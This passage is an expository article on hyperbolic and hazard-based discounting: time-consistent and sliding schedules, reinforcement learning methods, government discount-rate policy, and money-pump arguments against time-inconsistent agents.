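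The equivalence between discounting and a hazard holds only if the agent cannot affect the hazard. If a safer route halved the hazard, an agent that actually faced the hazard would gain from taking that route, while an agent with a fixed discount factor would not. Fedus and colleagues acknowledge that real hazards may depend on what the agent does.

In 1998, Peter Sozou considered a hazard rate that is constant but unknown. Averaging the chance of survival over possible hazard rates is mathematically the same as averaging discount factors over possible interest rates, so an exponential distribution over hazard rates with mean k again gives the hyperbola 1/(1+kt). Other beliefs about the hazard rate give other curves. The table compares three beliefs with the same mean of 5% per step.

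| Steps ahead | Hazard known to be 5% | Any hazard from 0% to 10% equally likely | Exponential distribution with mean 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 400 | about 1 in 485 million | 0.025 | 0.048 |

### What an agent learns by surviving

Sozou's exponential distribution is a gamma distribution with α = 1. The chance of surviving s steps at hazard h is e^(−hs), so an agent that has survived that long should multiply its initial probability density by this amount. As in gamma discounting, this replaces β with β + s, and the estimated hazard falls from α/β to

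α/(β + s)

The estimate falls because a high hazard would probably have ended the task already. Seen from step s, the chance of lasting until a later step t is ((β+s)/(β+t))^α. To compare rewards at two later steps t₁ and t₂, divide the chance of reaching t₂ by the chance of reaching t₁. The term β + s cancels, leaving

((β + t₁)/(β + t₂))^α

This does not depend on s. The agent's estimate of its chance of surviving rises, but the relative weight of the two dates never changes, so the agent has a fixed-date schedule.

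For example, if α = 1 and β = 20, the initial hazard estimate is 5%. The agent can choose between 100 units at step 50 and 150 units at step 70.

| | Value of 100 at step 50 | Value of 150 at step 70 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 28.6 | 33.3 | Wait |
| At step 50, after updating | 100 | 116.7 | Wait |
| At step 50, with the original weights restarted | 100 | 75 | Take 100 |

By step 50, the updated hazard estimate is 1.4%. An agent that restarts its hyperbolic discount curve still uses 5%, as if it had not survived those 50 steps, and abandons its plan.

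In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin therefore distinguish two meanings of hyperbolic discounting: being more patient when both rewards in a choice are far away than when both are near, and changing one's mind about a single choice as its dates approach. Sozou's model explains only the first. They add that it predicts the opposite of the second, because someone who has survived should discount less and be even more determined to wait. But with a single hazard, the calculation shows that the preference stays exactly as strong in relative terms. Their prediction would hold if the agent also saw other things survive the same unknown hazard independently, which would be further evidence that the hazard is low.

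### When the plan can change

The result depends on the same hazard persisting throughout, but hazards are often specific to particular rewards. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of a lender, who should charge interest according to the borrower's risk of default. The lender can learn little about the next borrower from one borrower's good record. If the hazard is drawn anew for each offer, the agent should return to its original estimate each time, and its choices across offers will depend only on delay.

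Suppose that at step 50 the agent learns that waiting for the 150 units would expose it to a new hazard, independent of the one it has survived. If its initial estimate of this hazard is also 5%, its chance of lasting another twenty steps is 0.5, so it should take the 100 units. Had it known about the new hazard at the start, it would have valued the 150 units at only 21.4 and planned to take the 100. The agent changes its plan only because it learned something new. If the hazard were redrawn at every step, the agent would learn nothing from surviving, and its discount rate would be constant.

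An observer who sees only separate offers could therefore mistake a sensible agent for one that reverses its plans. To tell them apart, the observer has to offer a choice, wait, and then offer the same choice again, with no new information about the risks.

Dasgupta and Maskin show that uncertain timing can produce a real change of choice, even when the hazard is known. Suppose the agent can wait for only one of two rewards, 100 units expected at step 10 or 145 units expected at step 20. The hazard is 5% per step, and each step before a reward's expected date adds 2 percentage points to the probability that it arrives early. At the start, the larger reward is worth 68.7 and the smaller one 64.3. If neither has arrived by step 10, half the time in which the larger reward could arrive early has passed. It is then worth 94.5, so the agent should take the 100. The agent would have foreseen this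 switch and would not want to prevent it. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals an urge to switch in such cases, and that the urge misleads them when rewards cannot arrive early.

### A hyperbolic agent made of exponential ones

Standard reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus γ times the value of what follows. This works because exponential discounting shrinks every later reward by the same factor at each step. A hyperbola does not, so the same shortcut fails. Fedus and colleagues got around this by writing the hyperbola as an average of exponential discount factors:

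1/(1+kt) = ∫ γ^(kt) dγ, with γ running from 0 to 1

For any given policy, the hyperbolic value of an action is therefore the average of its exponential values. Their agent approximates this average with a weighted sum of a limited number of exponential values, which it learns in parallel using one neural network with a separate output for each discount factor. It leaves out discount factors very close to 1 because they can make learning unstable, so the approximation gets worse at very long horizons.

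They first tested the method in Pathworld, a simple environment where the agent chooses one path at the start and follows it until it reaches the end or dies. Path i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i at the end. Each episode has its own hidden hazard, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 5%, so path i is worth i/(1+0.05i²) on average. Paths 4 and 5 are the best, at 2.22 each. An agent that assumed the hazard was always 5% would choose path 3, which is worth 2.07, and would value path 10 at 0.07 instead of 1.67.

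The hyperbolic agent's path values had a mean squared error of 0.002 when its belief about the hazard was right, compared with 0.566 for the best exponential agent, which uses a single discount factor. This advantage depended on a good guess about k. The hyperbolic agent's error rose to 0.493 when its k was twice the true value and to 0.814, worse than the best exponential agent, when its k was half the true value. When the hazard came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235 and the best exponential agent's was 0.266. The agent chooses only once in Pathworld, so the experiment cannot test whether it would keep to a plan.

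The second test used Atari video games, a common benchmark. Adding the method to a strong existing agent, Rainbow, improved results in 14 of 19 games. But the new agent both learned over several horizons and used hyperbolic values to choose its actions. To separate the two effects, Fedus and colleagues built an agent that learned over the same horizons but chose its actions using a single exponential discount factor. It did about as well as the hyperbolic agent. The gain therefore seems to have come from learning over several horizons, which gives the network more to predict and can improve its internal representation of the game. The games also have little of the uncertain hazard that would make hyperbolic discounting useful.

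Learning several horizons improved C51, a simpler agent than Rainbow, in nine of ten games. But it interacted badly with Rainbow's method of choosing which past experiences to learn from, and Rainbow performed worse in four of ten games.

### Making the policy depend on time

Fedus and colleagues' agent applies the same weights at every step, however long it has been running. It has a sliding schedule, although the argument from uncertain hazards supports a fixed-date one. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, corrected this for agents that act in continuous time. They write S(t) for the chance of surviving until time t, and at time s they weight a reward at t by S(t)/S(s), the chance of reaching t given survival so far. The value V of a state x then also depends on the time, and the best policy satisfies

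h(t) V(x, t) = max [reward rate + ∂V/∂t + expected change in V as the state moves]

The maximum is over the available actions. The left side is the expected loss per unit of time from the risk of ending. The right side contains the immediate reward, the gain from becoming more confident of survival, and the effect of moving to a better or worse state. With a constant hazard, the term ∂V/∂t disappears and the equation reduces to the standard one.

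Schultheis and colleagues also found a limit on how slowly the discount factor can fall. With a gamma distribution over hazards, an agent that receives one unit of reward per unit of time expects (β+s)/(α−1) more units after surviving until time s. This expectation is finite only if α is above 1. Sozou's simple hyperbola has α = 1, so a steady reward that could go on forever would have infinite value. With α = 2 and β = 20, the expected remaining reward is 20 units at the start and 70 after fifty steps, whereas under a known hazard it would never change.

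Schultheis and colleagues trained a neural network to satisfy the equation at randomly chosen states and times, and tested it on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent could spend or invest its income. It spent at first, when the risk of ending seemed high, and invested later. In the other, it moved along a line, first to a small reward nearby and later to a larger one far away. With exponential discounting, the best action in a given state did not change over time. The researchers call these switches preference reversals, but the agent planned them from the start, so they are not evidence of the instability that a sliding schedule can cause.

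Their method can also use the timing of an agent's switches between actions to infer how it discounts, because both actions must have equal value at the moment of a switch. In simulations, the estimates of α and β were close to the true values. The method assumes that the observer already knows the agent's rewards and how its environment works.

### Recent methods

*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (Ko and Huh, 2026) sorts discount schedules by two properties. A schedule is *multiplicative* if discounting from s to u and then from u to t gives the same result as discounting directly from s to t. It is *time-homogeneous* if the discount depends only on the delay. Apart from not discounting at all, only exponential discounting has both properties. Survival weights are multiplicative, so a Bellman equation still works if values can depend on time. A hyperbolic schedule that restarts at every moment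 is time-homogeneous but not multiplicative, so the usual Bellman equation fails.

For schedules that are not multiplicative, Ko and Huh look for an *equilibrium policy*, which the agent never gains by briefly deviating from, given how it will act later. Their method simulates many futures from the current moment, calculates how a small change in the present state would affect total discounted reward, and uses this to choose an action. On a control task with survival weights, its error was 0.015 in one setting, versus 0.25 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On an investment problem with a restarting hyperbola, its average error in consumption was 0.003, versus 0.064 for the best competing method. Unlike PPO, the method needs a simulator through which it can calculate these effects.

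Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, repaired Fedus and colleagues' agent more directly. If exponential discount factor γᵢ starts with weight wᵢ, its weight at step t becomes

wᵢγᵢ^t / Σ wⱼγⱼ^t

This is the same survival calculation, because γᵢ^t is the chance of surviving t steps if γᵢ is the chance of surviving each one. If the values 0.9 and 0.99 for γᵢ start with equal weights, surviving fifty steps raises the weight on 0.99 to 99%.

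Moghimi and colleagues compared this agent with several others on 50 Atari games, training each agent three times per game.

| Compared with | Games in which the updated weights did better | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted hyperbola | 39 of 50 | 18% |
| Restarted hyperbola that also sees the time | 33 of 50 | 8% |
| Several horizons, acting on the largest discount factor | 36 of 50 | 17% |
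| Single discount factor of 0.99 | 40 of 50 | 51% |

Part of the gain over the restarted hyperbola comes from the agent seeing the time. The rest may not come entirely from consistency, because the updated weights also make the agent more patient as a game goes on, which could increase its total reward. Neither exponential agent saw the time, so the last two comparisons do not isolate the effect of the discount schedule.

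In another experiment, an agent could pay for a financial goal in period 15 or save for one worth twice as much in period 30. It achieved the early goal 44% of the time with hyperbolic discounting (k = 0.05) and 27.5% of the time with exponential discounting (a discount factor of 0.99). Moghimi and colleagues describe this as preference reversal, but greater impatience could explain the difference even if the agent's preference never reversed, because between periods 15 and 30 the hyperbola reduces a reward's value by 30% and the exponential by only 14%.

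Other work varies the discount factor for different reasons. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each step its own discount factor and policy, much as bond traders use different interest rates for different dates. It also allows factors above 1, which correspond to negative discount rates.

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that learns how to weight ten discount factors in each state. In tests on three small tasks in sequence, the best fixed horizon varied from 16–32 steps for gathering scattered rewards to 128 steps for reaching a distant prize before it disappeared. The agent earned 36 to 40 of a possible 40 points after each switch, although on the last task most runs did not settle on the discount factors that had worked best individually. The agent learns the weights to collect more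 undiscounted reward, and they do not represent beliefs about survival, so its apparent patience can change whenever its task does.

A single measured discount rate can hide these differences. *Why wait?* recommends that experiments vary the hazard separately from how rewards grow, fluctuate or spoil, because each can make waiting more or less attractive.

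## When a declining rate makes an agent change its plans

Suppose an agent gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1+t). On Monday it can choose between 16 units on Tuesday and 30 units on Wednesday. The 16 units are worth 8 and the 30 units are worth 10, so the agent plans to wait. On Tuesday the 16 units are immediate and worth 16, while the 30 units are still a day away and worth 15. The agent takes the 16, although it has learned nothing since Monday.

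The agent changes its plan because it resets its weights every day, counting from that day. On a *sliding schedule* like this one, a reward's weight depends only on how far away it is. On a *fixed-date schedule*, each date (or each age of the agent) keeps the same weight relative to every other date. An agent that kept Monday's weights, 1/2 for Tuesday and 1/3 for Wednesday, would always value a unit on Wednesday at two thirds of a unit on Tuesday.

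| | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, either schedule | 8 | 10 | Wait |
| Tuesday, sliding schedule | 16 | 15 | Take 16 |
| Tuesday, fixed-date schedule | 16 | 20 | Wait |

An agent that discounts because of an unknown hazard, and updates its estimate as it survives, has a fixed-date schedule of this kind.

The two schedules have identical weights on Monday, so we cannot tell from the shape of the curve which one an agent has. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, gives the example of a father planning in 2008 for his eight-year-old daughter. He might discount at 10% a year until 2015 and at 5% afterwards, because he expects her to become more patient. In 2014 he would still apply 5% to the years after 2015, so he would keep his plan. He would change it only if he always applied 10% to the next seven years, whatever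 the current date.

A reversal can also favour the future. Rasmusen points out that someone who always cares little about the current year will plan to spend money in five years and then put off spending it. Economists often use a simpler sliding schedule, *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, which has one sharp drop between now and later. In Rasmusen's example, a reward loses 23% of its weight if it comes in a year instead of today, and 4% for each further year. An agent that discounts this way changes its mind only when one of its options becomes immediate.

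### Which schedules are consistent

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked under what conditions a person will carry out a plan they are free to reconsider. He distinguished two reasons for giving weight to a future date. Someone may look forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because the day is near or because it is their birthday, and only the first reason changes as the day approaches.

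For sliding schedules, he proved that only exponential discounting keeps plans intact. Let w(d) be the weight of a reward d days away, with w(0) = 1. If one reward is d days away and another comes s days after it, the later reward's weight relative to the earlier one's is w(d+s)/w(d). Plans stay intact only if this ratio doesn't change as the rewards get closer. When the earlier reward arrives, d is zero and the ratio is w(s), so w(d+s) must always equal w(d)w(s). Among declining schedules, only exponential ones satisfy this equation. The schedule w(d) = 1/(1+d) doesn't, because a one-day delay halves the weight of an immediate reward but lowers the weight of a reward 99 days away by only about 1%.

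Exponential discounting is still the usual starting point in the theory of agents meant to succeed in any environment. Kim and Lee (2026) use it for the main analysis in *A Model-Free Universal AI* and leave other schedules to an appendix. But Strotz's proof that other schedules make an agent change its plans applies only when the discount on a reward depends on its delay from the present rather than on its date.

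Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, found the general condition. They let the agent have a separate schedule at every step, and write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number α_k such that

d(k, t) = α_k d(1, t) for all t from k onwards

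Each later schedule must be a rescaling of the first. Rescaling multiplies the value of every plan by the same number, so the best plan stays the best.

Suppose the first schedule treats one unit at a later date as worth half a unit at an earlier date, while a subsequent schedule treats it as worth 0.4. If the agent can have 0.45 units at the earlier date or one unit at the later date, it will first plan to wait and then take the 0.45. A choice like this exists whenever the two ratios differ, so a consistent agent must keep the same ratio for every pair of dates still ahead, which makes the subsequent schedule a rescaling of the first over those dates.

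Tying any set of weights to fixed dates makes it consistent. For example, an agent that counts all rewards equally up to step 1,000 and none after that is consistent, but one that always counts only the next 1,000 rewards is not. A declining rate can also be consistent. If the weight of a reward is 1/t², where t is the agent's age when the reward arrives, a reward at age 200 always has a quarter of the weight of one at age 100. The agent looks further ahead as it grows older, but it never abandons a plan without new information.

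### Postponing a reward for ever

Lattimore and Hutter show how badly an inconsistent agent can do. Their agent values the current reward and the next one equally and ignores all later rewards. At each step it can wait or collect a one-time reward, which grows from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. At the first step the agent plans to wait and collect 2/3, but at the second it prefers to wait for 3/4. It keeps postponing in this way, so it never collects the reward. An agent with exponential discounting and γ = 0.9 would collect 3/4 at the third step.

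Many game-playing programs have the same kind of horizon because they search a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter think serious failures are rare in these programs, presumably because few games have rewards that keep growing in this way.

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested several discount schedules on a simulated agent that had a correct model of its environment and planned by sampling possible futures. At every step, the agent could take 4 points immediately or start a six-step route that gave 1,000 points at the end. The table shows the results over 200 steps.

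| Schedule | Points earned | Actions that departed from the previous step's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ of 0.4 or less | 792 | 0 |
| Exponential, γ of 0.6 or more | 33,000 | 0 |
| Sliding hyperbola, k = 1.8 | 792 | 200 |
| Sliding hyperbola, other values of k from 1 to 3 | 792 or 33,000 | 0 |
| Weights that depend on the agent's age | 15,412 | 0 |

With k = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 points once more and then go for the 1,000. The agent with age-dependent weights took the 4 points for about 100 steps, alternated between the two rewards for a while, and then always went for the 1,000. Its behaviour changed, but the researchers detected no departure from its plans.

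The parameter values are less reliable than the pattern. With weights of 1/(1+kt), the agent should have set out for the 1,000 points at once for every k tested, and endless postponement should begin only when k is about 8. With the stated age-dependent weights, the agent should also have gone for the large reward from the start. The simulation shows that a working planner can postpone a reward for ever, but not how impatient it must be to do so.

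### When small inconsistencies matter

A computer rounds its numbers, so even an exponential agent may be slightly inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter prove a limit on the cost. Let D(j, k) be the total difference between the weights that schedules j and k give to dates still ahead, and let T be a step after which no reward of any value remains. Measured by its first schedule, the agent loses at most

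D(1, T) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(T−1, T)

compared with following its first plan. For instance, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent with γ = 0.99 ignores everything more than 1,000 steps ahead. The limit on its loss is then 0.009, out of a possible total of 99. If it ignores everything more than 100 steps ahead, the limit is 46 out of a possible 63, which guarantees very little, although the actual loss may be much smaller.

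The limit is a sum, so many small changes can still add up to a large loss. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that ignores the current reward and weights all later rewards equally up to a final date. From one step to the next, the weight changes for only one date. The agent can start a steady income at any time, and the income is slightly higher the later it starts. Waiting another step forfeits only the current reward, which the agent ignores, so it keeps waiting. With a final date 100 steps away, it collects one reward instead of nearly a hundred.

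The theorem therefore protects well against rounding errors but poorly against restarting a steep schedule. With weights of 1/(1+t), each restart raises the limit by 1, the full weight of an immediate reward.

### Governments that restart their schedules

A government that uses Weitzman's averaging can change its plans for good or bad reasons. Suppose the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% forever, and a project would cost 60 units in year 50 and return 100 units in year 70.

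| When the government compares the two dates | Value in year 50 of the 100 units | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 79 | Plan to build |
| Year 50, having learned that the rate is 1% | 82 | Build |
| Year 50, having learned that the rate is 7% | 25 | Cancel |
| Year 50, with the original averages restarted | 53 | Cancel |

It is consistent for a later government to cancel because the rate turned out to be 7%. Today's government would agree that its successor should cancel in that case, and could write the condition into the plan. But if the later government cancels because an official has reused the original table, the decision is inconsistent, since the government has learned nothing new.

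*Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?* (Arrow, Cropper and colleagues, 2014) draws the same distinction. It adds that declining rates need not cause reversals if a planner discounts welfare at a constant rate and the decline comes only from uncertain growth. As growth becomes known, the planner revises the schedule in ways the original plan already allowed for.

They also report Newell and Pizer's advice to re-estimate the schedule regularly. This works if the new estimate uses what has happened to interest rates since the last one. In a random walk model, a schedule drawn up in year 50 would decline again, but it would start from the interest rate at that time. A government that restarts at 4% regardless ignores that information.

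By this standard, Britain was inconsistent for more than twenty years. Its 2003 schedule came from a 2002 report, Oxera's *Social time preference rate for use in long term discounting*. Under HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, officials in February 2026 were still supposed to apply standard discount factors to the years of each appraisal, so every appraisal restarted the schedule. An official in 2003 would have discounted from 2043 to 2034 at 3% a year, and an official in 2025 would have used 3.5%. New forecasts didn't cause the change, since Freeman and Groom note that the Treasury was still assuming growth of 2%, based on the years 1949 to 1999. The higher rate lowered the value of a benefit in 2043 relative to a cost in 2034 by only about 4%.

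The cut in the starting rate to 3% in October 2026 was at least partly a result of learning, because Freeman and Groom had recommended a lower growth forecast. They also want each five-yearly review to concentrate on growth. That could keep plans stable if reviewers check whether the slowdown behind much of the recommended decline has happened. If it has, they should lower the starting rate, because starting again at 3% would reverse some of today's decisions for no good reason.

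France's 2005 schedule also counted years from the present. The 2023 US guidance on assessing regulations, Circular A-4, came closer to a fixed-date schedule. It listed long-term rates by calendar year, from 2% for effects up to 2079 to 1.1% for much later ones, and called for an update every three years. The Office of Management and Budget restored the 2003 version in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In April, the office's director, Vought (2025), told agencies in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* to return to the 1992 version of the guidance on federal programmes. The constant rates in the restored Circular A-4 cannot cause reversals, but they leave out the effect of lasting uncertainty.

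### Naive, sophisticated and precommitted agents

An agent with a sliding schedule may be *naive*, and not foresee its own reversals, or *sophisticated*, and foresee them. If the earlier choice between 16 units on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday also includes 9 units on Monday, the naive agent turns down the 9 because it expects to get the 30, which are worth 10 to it on Monday. On Tuesday it takes the 16 instead, which were worth only 8 to it on Monday. The sophisticated agent knows that it won't wait until Wednesday, so it takes the 9. It would give up as much as one unit to be able to bind itself on Monday to wait. The naive agent loses out even though nobody is trying to exploit it, and a trader who could predict its reversals might take more from it.

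Strotz described all three kinds of behaviour. He called the naive person a spendthrift, and said that someone with more insight could either *precommit*, by removing later options or attaching penalties to them, or choose the best plan they would actually follow. He used precommitment himself by having his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although this cost him interest. He thought people precommit less often than they otherwise would because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities will arise, so they value keeping their options open.

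Precommitment also raises the question of whose preferences should count, since the agent on Tuesday will regret what the agent on Monday did. Strotz compared a person over time to a series of different people and saw no neutral way to choose between them. But he suggested letting people bind themselves as long as the commitment starts a couple of years later, because someone deciding in 1955 how to divide money between 1960 and 1970 is not giving in to an immediate temptation.

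Foresight alone does not always help. Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility and weights of 1/(1+t) has 110 units to consume over three days. Its best plan on the first day is to consume 60, then 30, then 20. On the second day it will want to divide the remaining 50 into about 33 and 17. A sophisticated agent foresees this but still consumes 60 on the first day. It has a reason to leave less, because its later self will spend too much too soon, and a reason to leave more, because the third day will get too little. With logarithmic utility, these reasons cancel out. With an η of 2, it would save slightly more than a naive agent.

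Strotz believed that someone who plans consistently in this way acts like an exponential discounter whose constant rate is the declining schedule's rate for the very near future. That rate generally overstates the planner's impatience. For weights of 1/(1+t), it is 100% a day. But a consistent planner with logarithmic utility that could adjust its consumption continuously over 100 days would at first reduce consumption by only about 21% a day.

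Lattimore and Hutter treat this kind of planning as a game between the agent's successive selves. Each self chooses the action for one step and judges the results by its own discount schedule. If the game has a last step, the agent can work backwards, first finding what the last self would do, then what the self before it would do in response, and so on. The solution is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which no self could do better by changing its action, whatever has happened before. Lattimore and Hutter prove that one exists even in an endless game, provided that the value of very distant rewards shrinks to zero.

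In the example of the ever-growing reward, this keeps the agent from waiting for ever. Each self should wait if it expects the next one to collect, because the reward will be larger, and should collect if it expects the next one to wait, because it does not care about anything after that. So there are two equilibria. The selves at odd-numbered steps would collect in one, and those at even-numbered steps would collect in the other. The agent gets 1/2 at the first step or 2/3 at the second, whereas a naive agent gets nothing.

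The first self prefers the second equilibrium, but it gains from waiting only if the second self then collects. The second self would also rather wait if it expected the third to collect, and the theory does not determine which expectation is right. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to give an agent a consistent schedule from the start. A sophisticated agent must also know exactly how its weights will change at every future step. They also prove that no single discount schedule can reproduce the choices of some sophisticated agents, which can make their behaviour hard to interpret from outside.

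## Whether such an agent can be exploited or will rewrite itself

An agent that reverses its plans may pay for a trade and then pay again to undo it. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) shows how an artificial general intelligence (AGI) might reverse its plans when choosing between 16 units on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. Suppose the agent weights a reward t days away by 1/(1+t) and starts with a claim to the 16 units, and a trader offers it two swaps.

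| Day | Trade | Gain by the agent's current weights | Price | What the agent then holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16 on Tuesday for 30 on Wednesday | 10 − 8 = 2 | 1 | 30 on Wednesday |
| Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday for 16 now | 16 − 15 = 1 | 0.5 | 16 on Tuesday |

The agent accepts both trades and ends up with the 16 units it started with, less 1.5. This is called a *money pump*. The trader could have charged almost 2 units on Monday and almost 1 on Tuesday. The trader never has to deliver the 30 units, because the agent gives up its claim to them before Wednesday.

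The best-known money pumps exploit circular preferences. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, someone who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A pays a dean for a series of swaps and ends up back at A with $60 less. The dean can then immediately repeat the process. *Money pumping*, a forum post, calls this a strong pump, and contrasts it with a weak pump, which takes money only once from each set-up. The pump in the table is weak because the trader needs a new pair of rewards once Tuesday has passed. At one pair a week, the trader would make 78 units a year.

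### What the trader needs

The trader has to trade with the agent both before and after its preference reverses. If the agent's weights change continuously through the day, it prefers the 30 units until about three and a half hours before the 16 units arrive, so two trades on Monday morning would earn the trader nothing extra.

Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, adds that an exploiter must know that the agent will change its mind, and at what prices. If on Tuesday the agent still preferred to wait, the trader would have to deliver 30 units in return for 16 and the payment of 1, a loss of 13. The trader makes only 1.5 when the pump works, so it must be right about nine times in ten to break even.

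A business with many customers needs less information about each one, because it only needs to know how they behave on average. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes an agent that buys a gym membership intending to exercise, then prefers to go home. Many people pay for annual memberships they hardly use, although they may just be overconfident about how often they will go.

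The trader must also have no competitors. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, considers a naive agent with logarithmic utility that always gives each later day half the weight of the current day. The agent starts with 3 units to consume on the first day, 2 on the second and 1 on the third.

| | With a single trader | With competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
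| After trading on the first day | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on the second day | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

On the first day the agent wants to spread its later consumption evenly, but on the second it wants to consume more that day. A single trader charges for both changes and takes about 6% of the agent's six units. Competing traders undercut each other until they exchange units one for one, so the agent ends up with what it had. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove more generally that in a competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces its original holdings, as long as the value it gets from consuming on one day does not depend on its consumption on other days.

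This weakens a common argument about which agents survive. Ainslie (2010), in *The Core Process in Addictions and Other Impulses*, reports the usual view that competition favours consistent agents, because rivals can money-pump an inconsistent agent by buying something from it when it values that thing too little and selling it back when it values it more. But if there are many such rivals, they compete away the profit. That may also explain why a supposedly widespread bias leads to so little money-pumping, a question raised in the forum post *Does Hyperbolic Discounting Really Exist?* People could have the bias but rarely meet anyone in a position to exploit it.

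### What foresight changes

A sophisticated agent knows on Monday that it will swap back on Tuesday. If it paid 1 for the 30 units, it would end up with the 16 units again after paying for two swaps, so it refuses the trade and keeps the 16.

The agent still wants the 30 units, and it would pay up to 2, the difference between 10 and 8, for a binding commitment to wait. (If it could also take 9 units on Monday, as in the earlier version of this example, it would pay only 1.) The seller of the commitment may make as much as the trader would have, but this time the agent gets something in return, because it ends up with 30 units on Wednesday instead of 16 on Tuesday.

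The agent might be able to commit itself to waiting with a penalty it never has to pay. Suppose it promises on Monday to give a neighbour 1.1 units if it takes the 16. On Tuesday, taking the 16 would leave it with 14.9, and waiting is worth 15, so it waits. But the neighbour could offer on Tuesday to cancel the promise for 0.5 units. The agent would then get 15.5 by taking the 16, and both of them would gain. An agent that foresees this needs a partner who will refuse to renegotiate.

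Laibson lists this among the conditions for a commitment contract to work. The agent must also know that it needs one, the contract must allow for unpredictable events, and mistakes must be unlikely, because an irreversible contract makes them permanent.

A sophisticated agent that cannot commit to a plan can harm itself even in a competitive market. Suppose Laibson's agent foresees its own behaviour and starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for three successive days. It knows that on the second day it will move some consumption forward from the third. If it consumed 2.5 on the first day, it would end up with 2.5, 2.33 and 1.17. It prefers to consume 3 on the first day, which leads to 3, 2 and 1. This is worse than what it started with by the weights it uses on any of the three days, so it would have been better off unable to trade.

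Foresight does not stop every money pump either. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, describes an agent that expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday it values a Thursday unit at 0.8 Wednesday units, but by Tuesday it values one at only 0.2. On Monday it gives up 20 Wednesday units for 30 on Thursday, which leaves 40 and 90. On Tuesday it gives up 40 Thursday units for 10 on Wednesday, which leaves 50 on each day, 10 fewer than it would have had without trading.

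Ahmed says the agent would accept both trades even if it saw them coming. That is correct if the second offer comes whatever the agent does on Monday. The agent knows it will accept on Tuesday, so refusing the first trade would leave it with 70 and 20, worth 86 Wednesday units by Monday's weights, while accepting both gives 50 and 50, worth 90. If the second offer came only to agents that had accepted the first trade, a sophisticated agent would refuse the first and keep 60 and 60, worth 108. The 16/30 pump likewise fails against a sophisticated agent, because an agent that never bought the 30 units has nothing to swap back. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, note that some pumps against circular preferences also work on agents that reason backwards from their last choice.

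### Whether the reversals are irrational

People often object that any sliding schedule that is not exponential makes an agent's current preferences conflict with its later ones. For example, the agent pays on Monday to secure the 30 units, then pays on Tuesday to get rid of them.

Miller and Yampolskiy reply that economists' definition of rationality allows this. An agent is rational if it can compare any two options, never ranks options in a circle, and chooses the option it ranks highest. The agent meets these conditions on both Monday and Tuesday, although its ranking changes. Two people are not irrational just because they disagree, and Miller and Yampolskiy think the same applies to an agent that disagrees with its past self. They add that exponential discounting does not follow from rationality. The economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, stressed how arbitrary its assumptions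 were.

A trader can profit from two people with different tastes and still leave each with something they wanted. The pump differs from the two-person case because one agent makes both payments, and the first is for 30 units that never arrive. Ahmed therefore calls such preferences inefficient at the very least, and thinks this gives us a reason to call them irrational.

He uses the point against Parfit's argument that people may care less about their distant future because fewer memories and character traits connect them to it. Suppose someone loses half their memories each day but only a fifth of their traits, and gives both equal weight. Tomorrow's well-being then counts 0.65 times as much as today's, and each further day of delay reduces the weight by a smaller percentage, as in Weitzman's averaging. But here the schedule restarts each day, because each day's self has new memories to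 lose. A person who discounted this way would reverse their plans, even if their original reason for discounting was good.

Callender is not persuaded that being exploitable shows that someone is irrational. People rarely meet anyone who knows exactly when they will change their minds, and they can reasonably assume that they never will meet such a person. He also doubts that we should always stick to our earlier preferences. Someone who buys a bright orange car because they wanted one ten years ago seems more strange than rational. He cites a study in rural Nigeria in which 43% of people changed their choices between two dates, but only about half of those had shown a changing discount rate at a single date. Some had suffered unexpected falls in income, which is a good reason to want money sooner.

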